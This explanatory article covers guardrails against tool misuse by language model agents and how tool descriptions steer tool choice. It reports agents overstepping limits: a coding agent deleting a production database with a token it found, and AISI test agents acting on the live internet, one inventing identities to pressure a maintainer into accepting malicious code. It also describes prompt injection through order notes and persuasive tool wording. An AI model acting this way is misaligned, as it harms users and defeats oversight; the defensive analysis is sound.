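# Guardrails against tool misuse by language model agents, and how tool descriptions shape agents' decisions

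## How does an agent call a tool, and what counts as misuse?

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer runs it in a loop with tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email, looking up an order, editing a file or moving money. The model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next request. Agents now answer customers, manage servers and write software. Because software acts on the model's requests, a wrong guess by the model, or an instruction that a stranger planted in an email, can lead to a deleted database. Guardrails are the measures developers take to prevent such outcomes, from a line in the agent's instructions to a check in code that blocks the request.

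### One turn of the loop

The program around the model is the harness. At each turn it assembles the text that the model will read: the developer's instructions, the user's request, a record of what has happened so far, and a definition of every available tool. Suppose a shop runs a support agent that can look up orders and pay money back. The definition of its refund tool might look like this:

```json
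{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund a customer's payment for an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number, e.g. A-1042"
      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount to refund, in euros"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
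  }
}
```

`inputSchema` contains the argument schema, a machine-readable description of which arguments the tool takes and which values are valid. Here it requires one text argument and one number.

A customer writes that the €40 lamp in order A-1042 arrived broken. The model reads the complaint together with the definition and emits the name of the tool and two arguments, which the harness packs into a request (real requests carry some further metadata):

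```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40 }
  }
}
```

No money has moved yet, because the model has only written text in an agreed format. The harness can run the call, hold it until a person approves, or refuse it. If the harness runs it, the shop's payment code issues the refund and returns a line such as "Refunded 40.00 EUR for order A-1042". The harness adds that line to the model's context, which is the text the model reads on its next turn, and the loop repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call.

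The JSON above follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A server offers tools. A client in the harness requests the server's list of tools, passes the definitions to the model and sends the model's calls back to the server. The standard is widely used, and its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). As a result, the definitions in an agent's context often come from someone other than the agent's developer. The definitions can also change, because the current specification allows a server to alter its list of tools over time (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Tools*).

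### Why the description carries so much weight

The model sees a tool's name, description and schema, but not its implementation. One shop's payment code might refuse any refund larger than the order total, while another's pays any amount requested. Both tools can have exactly the definition above, so the model can't tell them apart before calling one. It also can't learn from the definition whether a refund is final or whether a second call pays the customer twice. It has to guess from the wording and from any similar software in its training data.

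The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets a server attach annotations to a tool, for example that it is read-only or destructive. The specification requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is sensible because the server's author writes them and may be careless or hostile.

### What counts as misuse

Tool misuse, in the broad sense, is a tool call that exceeds what the user or the organisation authorised. If the support agent refunds €400 for the €40 lamp, the request is correctly formatted, the payment code works as intended, and the agent's credentials are valid. Ordinary security software has difficulty spotting the error because only the authority for that particular refund is missing.

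OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, listed "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" second in its list of risks for agentic applications, published that December. In *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead, Sotiropoulos (2026), gives the release-candidate wording, in which agents "misuse legitimate tools using prompt manipulation or privilege control", with results that include data leaks, unsafe operations and hijacked workflows. His example is a tool that accepts a loose command such as "clean old items". An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, and the agent deletes them without exceeding its permissions. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* paraphrases the entry slightly more broadly to include ambiguous instructions and unsafe chains of calls.

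OWASP's wording emphasizes attackers. Its list has a separate entry for the abuse of credentials, and the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, classifies the Replit coding agent that deleted a live database under "Rogue Agents". These categories suit a catalogue of risks, but the cause of a bad call is more useful for choosing a guardrail, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

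An agent can misuse a tool by mistake, because it has a false belief about the facts or about what the call will do. It can also overreach, when it understands the task but takes steps towards it that nobody approved. Or an outsider can manipulate it through prompt injection, by placing text in the data it reads so that it wrongly treats the text as an instruction. In an engineering post, Anthropic also distinguishes honest mistakes from what it calls overeager behaviour, which it says can be tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

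### Two documented cases

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relies largely on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment (a test version of the software) when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting cloud storage at the hosting company Railway, using an API token (a digital key) that it had found in an unrelated file. The storage turned out to hold the live database. Railway's setup did not require confirmation, and the deletion also erased the backups, which were stored close to the database. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent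 Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway later restored the data.

That call had two causes, a mistake and overreach. The agent was wrong about what it was deleting. It also used a key that nobody had given it for that purpose, which would have been overreach even if the storage had held only test data. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, its reply included "I guessed instead of verifying". That sentence is weak evidence about the cause because, as Live Science points out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation.

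The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a purer case of overreach. In July 2026 it set agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

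Nobody had manipulated these agents, and none of them broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download what they needed, and had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the permitted scope. This explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents went beyond that scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside these conditions, or to what extent the agents took the scenario to be fictional.

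Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure rather than a containment failure, meaning that the agent could do more than its operators intended. The label fits because narrower internet access would have made a difference, while isolating the agents more strongly from AISI's other systems would not. AISI is now building finer network controls into these tests.

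### Manipulation, and how often anyone is attacking

In the shop example, a prompt injection could arrive through a customer's delivery note. The agent looks up order A-1042, and the record includes the note, which contains a sentence posing as a manager's instruction to refund €400. The model receives the note in the same stream of text as its real instructions and has no formal way to distinguish instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes that event as a demonstration because no source documents harm to a customer.

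Their registry holds 487 public records from 2022 to 2026. Attacks or attempted attacks in the wild make up 110 records, of which 92 involved real harm. Another 92 records are safety failures with no adversary, and 87 of those involved real harm. The remaining 285 are vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, five of which involved harm. Among the records that involved real harm, failures without an attacker are therefore almost as common as attacks. Kumar and colleagues warn against inferring failure rates from these counts because public disclosures are a selective sample, and the registry also includes physical autonomous systems and cases where a person acted on a model's output. Even so, a developer who guards only against attackers leaves a large part of the known harm unaddressed.

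### Where a guardrail can act

The shop can first guard against misuse in the tool definition. It can leave `issue_refund` out of the tool list, state in the description that refunds are final, or set a maximum for `amount` in the schema. A maximum stops a call only if software enforces it. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all inputs, and recommends that clients pass validation errors back to the model so that it can correct the call.

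The developer can also write a rule into the agent's instructions, for example that a member of staff must handle refunds above the order total. Such a rule is easy to add and can express conditions that no schema can, but it works only to the extent that the model follows it. PocketOS had a rule of this kind. A gate is a check, in the harness or beyond it, that allows or blocks each call before it runs. It does not depend on the model's compliance.

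The credentials a tool acts with should also be limited. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should hold only the permissions its task needs, so the refund tool's key to the payment system should not also give access to payroll. A key that worked only in staging would have saved the PocketOS database, whatever the agent believed. Tools also hand out identifiers, such as the number of a shopping basket. Under the MCP specification, a server that authenticates its callers should not treat possession of such an identifier as authorisation, and should check the caller's authorisation on every call. Order numbers should be handled the same way, so that knowing the number A-1042 is not enough to get that order refunded.

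Finally, the server or the harness can control the output before the model reads it. If the order lookup returns the total, the date and the status but omits the delivery note, the planted sentence never reaches the model. But the agent can then no longer help a customer whose problem is described in the note.

None of these measures covers every cause. A clearer tool description may prevent a mistake but not an injection. Narrowly scoped credentials limit the damage from mistakes, overreach and manipulation, but they cannot distinguish a deserved €40 refund from an undeserved one.

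### AgentDojo and its scores

Testing a guardrail means measuring how much misuse it prevents and how much it interferes with legitimate tasks. Many experiments do this with AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark built by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools in total. The tools read and change each environment's state, such as the emails in an inbox or the transactions in an account.

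A security case combines a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. In the banking environment, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill from a file while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The attacker's text is in data that the agent will read while doing the user's task. There are 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, and pairing each user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases.

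After each run, fixed code checks the state of the environment and, for user tasks, the agent's answer. The benchmark does not use another model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

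These figures mean little in isolation. An agent that never calls a tool has an attack success rate of zero but completes almost none of its tasks. If an agent pays the user's bill and then also pays the attacker, the result counts as both a successful attack and a failure of utility under attack. An attack that only partly succeeds is scored as a failed attack. In one travel case, for example, the attack succeeds only if the agent both books the most expensive hotel in Paris and emails out the user's personal information. Every security case also involves an attacker, so a low attack success rate doesn't show whether an agent would have left the PocketOS database intact.

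## Do clearer tool descriptions make agents choose and use tools better?

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a finance assistant handles requests for last month's share prices well, but fetches several years of data when users ask what happened around last March. The paper traces the problem to the description of a real Yahoo Finance tool, `get_historical_stock_prices`. The description offered an argument called `period` and mentioned "start and end" as an alternative, but gave neither the exact names of those arguments nor a date format. The agent fell back on `period` and chose ranges much wider than it needed. With a modified copy of the server that had explicit `start_date` and `end_date` arguments in yyyy-mm-dd format, the agent requested only the relevant dates.

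The fix changed the tool's arguments as well as its wording, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of better prose. But it shows how a vague definition can lead to a mistake without any error message. Here the mistake made answers slow and expensive. A mistake with a tool that moves money could be worse. If the definition of the shop's `issue_refund` didn't specify that amounts are in euros, an agent might assume they are in cents, as in many payment systems, and request 4,000 for the €40 lamp.

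### How common are poor descriptions?

Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers, including 23 official servers from organisations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft. They looked for six components in each description: the tool's purpose, guidelines on when and how to use it, its limitations, an explanation of its parameters, examples, and sufficient length (at least three or four sentences). Three small language models from different developers scored each component from 1 to 5. An average below 3 counted as a "smell", a programmers' term for a sign of poor design that is not strictly an error. For a tool named `airbnb_search`, the models scored the purpose 3, 2 and 3, so its purpose counted as unclear.

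By this measure, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. The purpose was unclear in 56%, and about 89% lacked adequate guidance on when to use the tool. The entire description of PayPal's own tool for creating invoices was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." The team found no significant difference between official and community servers.

The 97.1% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes every tool whose description has even one weak component. The team drew the components from Anthropic's documentation and 15 tutorials, blog posts, forum threads and papers. The figure therefore measures how far descriptions depart from common advice, and a simple weather lookup may not need a list of limitations. If purpose is the only criterion, 44% of the tools pass, but only 10.4% pass if guidelines are also required. The 56% that fail the purpose criterion are more worrying,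 because an agent that can't tell what a tool does has little else to go on.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared descriptions with the code behind them, on 10,831 servers. A small model, gpt-4o-mini, listed the mismatches and omissions in each pair and sorted them into recurring types. The result was 18 types of defect in four families:

| Family | Types of defect, with the number of cases |
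|---|---|
| Accuracy | wrong parameter meaning (3,449); unclear boundaries (1,137); undeclared behaviour (931); behaviour that does not exist (572); wrong parameter type (203); behaviour inconsistent with the code (72) |
| Functionality | repeated tool names (7,894); confusing account of what the tool does (3,572); no conditions for use (2,972); confusing conditions for use (1,583) |
| Completeness | no account of return values (3,093); undescribed parameters (1,285); missing side effects (773); no parameter types (14) |
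| Conciseness | irrelevant detail (2,904); too many technical terms (467); useless qualifiers (324); repeated description (154) |

The two studies disagree on how common each defect is. Wang and colleagues found 2,972 cases with no conditions for use, far below the nine in ten that Hasan and colleagues report. The difference arises partly because Hasan and colleagues also counted vague guidance as a defect. Undeclared behaviour and missing side effects, the most serious defects for tool misuse, are among the rarer ones.

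### Does rewriting the descriptions help?

To test whether the defects matter, Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite the tool descriptions in MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 202 tools and 231 tasks in six areas, including finance, web search and navigation. They first ran the tools and gave the model logs of successful and failed calls, so that the examples and limitations in the new descriptions would reflect what the tools did. Agents based on four models then attempted the tasks. A task counted as completed only if it passed all of its automatic checks, an average of 3.3 per task.

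| Model | Tasks completed, original → rewritten | Average steps per task, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The median gain across the four models was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. Tiwari (2026), who develops software for testing MCP servers, repeats these figures in *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken* and dates a revision of the study to 31 May, so the revision seems to have left the main results unchanged.

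The evidence for the gain in success is stronger than the evidence for the increase in steps. For the first three models, Hasan and colleagues took the results for the original descriptions from the benchmark's own paper, because a full run cost between $75 and $600 per model. Some of the extra steps may therefore come from differences between the two teams' set-ups. Hasan and colleagues ran both versions of the descriptions only for Qwen3-Next, whose average number of steps fell by a quarter while its success rate rose. (They also report that 74% of its tasks took more steps, which is possible only if the others became much shorter.) But this model has a smaller context window, so it received descriptions without parameter explanations or examples, which may have kept its step count down.

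The study also reports worse results in 16.67% of cases. Each case is one model in one area, so this means that four of the 24 combinations got worse, not that one rewrite in six backfires, as Tiwari reads it. In three of those four, the percentages correspond to a single lost task, and some of the gains were just as small. The fourth decline was GLM-4.5 on web search, where completed tasks fell from 15 to 10 out of 55, but the web searches also ran through a different server from the one in the published baseline. The improvement in finance is hard to dismiss, since all four models gained there, by 15 to 32.5 points.

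The trial measured completed tasks, not unauthorised calls, so it provides only indirect evidence about misuse. An agent that understands its tools should make fewer mistakes. But if richer descriptions lead agents to take more steps, they also lead them to make more calls, and in a system that allows refunds and deletions, each additional call could cause harm.

### Which parts of a description matter?

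Anthropic's documentation favours detail. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes it as "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences on what the tool does, when to use it and when not to, what each parameter means, and what the tool does not return. Its example of a poor description is "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The better version adds which exchanges the tool covers, that the price is the latest trade in US dollars, and that the tool provides no other information about the company. For the shop's refund tool, the same advice might produce this:

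```text
Refund a customer's payment for an order. Look up the order first
and check its total. Amounts are in euros: 40 means €40.00. A refund
is final, and every call pays the customer again, so do not repeat
a call that may have succeeded. Do not use this tool for vouchers
or goodwill credit.
```

Hasan and colleagues tested how much of a tool description an agent needs by removing components in five combinations of model and subject area, with 192 tasks in total. No one set of components worked best in all five. In finance, GPT-4.1 completed 67.5% of the tasks when descriptions contained only purpose and guidelines, compared with 57.5% when they contained every component. In navigation, the same model did best with every component, completing 31% of the tasks, compared with 20% with only purpose and guidelines.

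The wording plausibly explains the finance result. The guidelines for the stock-price tool included advice to set the end date one day later than expected, because the tool returned the previous day's closing price. The limitations, which a model had written, included the remark that a "contradiction requires disambiguation" but no way to resolve it. Confusing instructions can thus keep useful ones from having an effect. The size of the difference is less reliable, because ten points in finance is only four tasks and the team identified the best combination for each area after seeing the results.

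### Which tool does an agent pick?

Wang and colleagues tested how agents choose tools separately from how they use them. For ten types of server, they wrote descriptions that were strong or weak in one of the four families, without changing the code. They distinguished the tools by random identifiers so that names could not influence the choice. They sent 100 queries for each server type, ranging from "Read file." to a detailed request with a full file path, and recorded which tool gpt-4o-mini selected.

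Clearly explaining what a tool does and when to use it had the largest effect on selection. The model selected tools with clear explanations for 17.8% of queries, compared with 6.2% when this information was poor, a difference of 11.6 points. Accuracy made a difference of 8.8 points, completeness 5.9 and conciseness 1.5. The selection rates are low, probably because the variants competed with each other for every query. Explaining the tool's function had the largest effect for very short queries, at 14.2 points. For the most detailed queries, accuracy, function and completeness had similar effects of 8 to 10 points.

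The result for accuracy is odd because the model had no access to the code and could not check which descriptions were accurate. It must have responded to something else about the accurate descriptions, such as more specific parameter descriptions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that improving one family may also affect another. A specific but false description might do just as well in this test, so an agent's choice of a tool is poor evidence that the tool's description is true.

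A second experiment used ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions, such as managing files. One server in each group had its description rewritten. The model chose the rewritten server for 72% of queries on average, with rates from 65% to 81% across the groups. The study's 20% baseline is the rate expected from random choice among five servers, not the server's own share before the rewrite. The true gain is therefore unknown, although the consistency across groups suggests that it is large. The choice among equivalent servers may matter little to users, but it matters a great deal to the servers' authors, who therefore have a reason to make their descriptions persuasive as well as clear.

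According to the Agentic AI Foundation, data from the tool vendor Arcade show that description quality influences selection more than tool names or context, and that better descriptions alone cut errors roughly tenfold. That effect is far larger than any in the academic trials, and Arcade has a commercial interest in the subject. The academic trials are also limited because gpt-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. Current agents run on far more capable models, which may be better at guessing what a poor description means.

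### Rewriting descriptions automatically

Ordinary software tests don't find these problems. As Tiwari points out, a tester who calls a tool directly has already made the choice the model would have to make. The test passes even if no agent would have picked that tool.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends testing tools with agents. The developer writes realistic tasks with checkable outcomes. In one example, a customer reports being charged three times for one purchase, and the agent has to find the relevant log entries and determine whether anyone else was affected. Agents attempt the tasks while the developer records their accuracy, tool calls, token use and errors. The developer then pastes the transcripts into a coding agent, which revises the tools and their descriptions. Finally, the developer checks the new versions on tasks that weren't used in the revision.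 Anthropic reports that this process made its internal tools perform better than the versions its researchers had written.

Such testing can find faults that a checklist would miss. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to queries, which skewed the results until Anthropic changed the tool's description. Testing may also avoid the extra steps seen in MCP-Universe. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* cites an Anthropic report in which an agent tested defective MCP tools and rewrote their descriptions, improving task completion time by 40%. The results may differ because the agent repaired failures it had observed, whereas Hasan and colleagues expanded every description, whether or not it had caused problems.

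But someone has to repeat this process for each new tool, and running an unfamiliar tool just to learn about it may be unsafe. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite descriptions without this process. One of their examples is a tool that looks up the year a scientific work was published. Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, the agent passed "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. When the description specified the full title of the work, the agent passed *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and the call was correct.

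For training, an agent ran on 2,189 artificial queries involving 991 working tools. A strong model rewrote each tool's description twice, first following general guidelines and then adding rules drawn from the failed calls. A small model then learned to produce the finished descriptions from the original definitions. At first, most of its training examples included a summary of what happened when the agent used the tool. The share with a summary gradually fell until the model could write a description from the definition alone.

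With GPT-4.1 as the agent and tools that were not in the training set, the trained model raised success on multi-step queries from 33.5% to 44.6%. The general guidelines alone raised it to 41.5%, so most of the gain did not require special training. On single-step queries, the guidelines did slightly better than the trained model. Training helped more on a set of film-database tasks from another benchmark, where success rose from 49.5% to 74.9%, compared with 58.0% with the guidelines. In all these tests, the researchers kept one error from affecting later steps by running the correct tool at every step, whatever the agent had chosen, which doesn't happen in real use.

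Guo and colleagues found smaller gains for the newer models they tested. On one part of a function-calling benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by 2.4 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.4. Sonnet started at about 63%, so it had room to improve more. Newer models may cope better with poor descriptions, or the descriptions in that benchmark may have been better to begin with.

For a developer concerned with misuse, the main danger of automatic rewriting is that the model may make up constraints, such as value ranges that the server does not enforce. Guo and colleagues warn that their model may do this, but they have not measured how often it happens. If a rewritten description gave the refund tool a limit of €100 that the payment code lacked, an agent would probably stay below it most of the time, so the developer might wrongly believe that the code enforced the limit.

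### Do examples of correct calls help?

A schema can require a due date to be text, but it does not show whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* recommends putting sample calls in the tool definition. For a support-ticket tool, three sample calls show how to format dates and user numbers, and that critical bugs need contact and escalation details while minor requests do not. Anthropic reports that sample calls raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in internal tests.

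Hasan and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant harm from removing the examples. Their percentages correspond to 57 of 192 tasks completed with full descriptions and 52 without examples. A test of this size could easily miss a real effect of a few points but would be very unlikely to miss one of 18 points.

Both results can be right, because the tests measured different things. Anthropic measured whether the arguments were correct, while Hasan and colleagues measured whether the whole task succeeded, and a task can fail for many reasons unrelated to arguments. Hasan and colleagues also removed examples from descriptions that already explained the parameters, limitations and proper use, so much of the information in the examples may have remained. When descriptions contained little besides the tool's purpose, examples sometimes helped a lot. In finance, descriptions with the purpose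 and examples led to a 62.5% success rate, compared with 40% for the purpose and parameter explanations. In navigation and web search, however, the purpose and examples were the worst combination they tried.

Whether examples help may also depend on the model. Microsoft points out that OpenAI recommends examples in its guide to function calling but warns that they may harm the performance of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic itself expects little benefit for simple tools, and it tells developers in its documentation to get the description right first. Each example adds roughly 20 to 50 tokens (pieces of text, often short words or parts of words) for simple inputs and 100 to 200 for complex ones. That is reasonable for a ticket tool with nested fields, but `issue_refund` takes only an order number and an amount, so one clear line about each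 should be enough.

### When there are too many tools

Tools with good descriptions can still interfere with one another. Microsoft calls it "tool-space interference" when tools that are reasonable individually make an agent less effective together. Its example is a system that can reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a browser, the command line and an MCP server. Switching to another branch of the code in the browser does not switch it on the command line, so the system can lose track of which version it is changing.

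Duplicate and similar names add to the confusion. Among 1,470 servers, Microsoft found 775 tools with name collisions. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, `send_message` on nine and `execute_command` on eight. Wang and colleagues counted far more repeated names, perhaps because Microsoft had first removed servers with identical features. Some software refuses to load two tools with the same name, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code adds a prefix to tell them apart. Prefixes don't help when names are only similar. Anthropic says a model may confuse `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, for example. That mistake could post a private message to a whole channel.

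Sentences added to clarify a tool also take up space in the model's context. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that tool definitions leave less room for tool outputs, the user's request and the model's own reasoning. In Anthropic's example, five servers with 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the conversation begins. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports that developers complained about prompts of around 11,700 tokens, 40% of which were MCP instructions, and about tools that failed because their descriptions were too long.

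Developers can offer an agent fewer tools or let it search for them. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at a time, and the Agentic AI Foundation advises splitting an agent in two if it needs more than about 40. In Anthropic's version of tool search, the developer marks tools as deferred, and the context starts with only a search tool and a few frequently used tools. When the model needs another tool, it searches the names and descriptions, and the platform adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the context. In Anthropic's example, this cut the tokens loaded at the start from about 77,000 to 8,700. In internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI now searches for MCP tools by default, according to *MCP Tool Search Goes Default* (2026).

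Guo and colleagues argue instead that a separate search stage is becoming unnecessary, because recent models can read up to a million tokens at once. They added up to 150 tools to each query and let the agent see them all. Success fell as the number of tools grew, but it fell 29% less with the rewritten descriptions than with the originals, and was on average 61% higher in relative terms. However, most of the added tools came from unrelated categories, which makes the test easier than one with many near-duplicates. Anthropic's accuracy gains also suggest that a model can choose badly even when all the tool definitions fit in its context.

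When an agent has to search for tools, descriptions matter more because they also affect whether it finds the right one. If an order-lookup tool is called `query_db_orders` and its description is "Execute order query", a search for customer purchases may not find it, and the agent will then never see its schema. Hasan and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested how much improving descriptions helps such searches.

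Deferring a tool doesn't restrict its use either, because the agent can still find and call anything in the library, including a tool that deletes storage.

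## Can wording alone make an agent favour one tool over an equivalent one?

When several tools can do the same job, the agent's choice determines whose code runs, who sees the user's data and, where tools charge per request, who gets paid. In one experiment, an agent chose a server with a rewritten description over four equivalent servers for 72% of queries. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of clearer wording from that of more persuasive wording, because a rewrite can change both.

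In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a tool description's wording. They took test cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with one request and one suitable tool, and added a second tool with an identical interface but an edited description. They ran every case with the tools in both orders so that a preference for the first tool listed would not be mistaken for an effect of the edit. A tool scored a point if the model called it with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones.

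Faghih and colleagues report that the single edit with the strongest effect on GPT-4.1 was adding an assertive line, which made it choose a tool up to seven times more often. One such line described the tool as the most effective for its purpose and included the phrase "should be called whenever possible". Claiming that the tool was "actively maintained" also had a strong effect, and mentioning companies such as OpenAI or Google reliably shifted choices. The team also varied length, tone and language and added usage examples, but none of these edits stands out in their summary of the results. An edit that combined several changes, including greater length, led both GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to use the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. If a model calls exactly one tool per request, that ratio means it chooses the edited tool more than about 91% of the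 time.

The team then tested the best edit of each kind against the others on 17 models. The assertive line and the combined edit were the most effective overall, and larger models and reasoning models remained vulnerable. Claims that a tool was maintained worked best on proprietary models, while company names and numerical claims had only a subtle effect.

### Does this still work on newer models?

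In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested two of these edits on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The assertive line raised the edited tool's share of choices by 49 percentage points on nano and 38 on mini, compared with a pair of identical descriptions. The combined edit raised it by 49 points on nano and 42.5 on mini. The largest possible increase from an even split is 50 points, so nano chose the edited tool almost every time.

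The main experiment tested the effect of ordinary praise in tool descriptions. Each trial offered two tools for one request, with descriptions of matching length. Some of the praise was bland, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". For comparison, other descriptions had a checkable fact added, such as the resolution of the forecast.

| Added to the description | GPT-5.4-nano, change in share (points) | GPT-5.4-mini, change in share (points) |
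|---|---|---|
| Superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity with developers | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of a good outcome | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

A checkable specification did about as well as one superlative, so the models gave facts no extra weight. Wang held back three areas of use for a final test. In those areas, the four kinds together still added 35 points on nano and 31 on mini, which was tested in only two of them, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect. The results are provisional because independent raters had not yet finished checking that the praise contained no factual claims.

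The effect of praise matters less when both tools can do the job, so Wang also praised tools that could not. When the inferior tool covered the wrong region or language, neither small model chose it. When its numerical limit was too low for the task, nano chose it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it, while mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request involving a 300 MB file, where one tool was limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Praise hardly ever led either model to choose a tool that requested unnecessary access to personal data, but the requests in that test stated that the task needed no such data, which few real users would mention.

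Models differ greatly in how much inflated tool descriptions sway them. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, planted tools with various flaws among the real ones and recorded which ones agents called. One kind had an inflated description, with phrases such as "research-grade". Asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` instead of the plain conversion tool. Across the six commercially hosted models, agents called an inflated tool in 21.6% of the tasks where one was present, a higher rate than for any other flaw. GPT-4.1 did so in 58%.

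Across all the flaws, planted tools received 31.1% of GPT-4.1's calls in the average task, compared with 17.8% of GPT-5.2's and 1.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT-4.1 was the most susceptible of the hosted models. It is also one of the two models the tenfold figure is based on, so that figure may not predict well how a more resistant model would behave.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only 3.4% of its calls to planted tools, but sales-heavy descriptions can still influence it. In an exploratory study by Wang, no single kind of praise shifted its choices, yet it chose a sales-heavy description over a neutral one in about 68% of trials. DeepSeek-V3 did so in about 95%. The sales-heavy descriptions were also longer and hinted at extra capabilities, so these figures don't measure the effect of praise alone.

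### Bias without any sales language

Agents also have strong preferences among tools that nobody has tried to promote. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five real, interchangeable web services, for tasks such as weather forecasts and translation, and sent 100 requests to each group. If a model chooses service i with probability Pᵢ and there are K services, the study's measure of bias is

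δ = ½ · Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

The score is the share of choices that would have to change for every service to be chosen equally often. With five services, a model that chose one of them 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time would score ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 on average. Applied to positions in the list instead of services, the formula gave values from 0.17 to 0.50.

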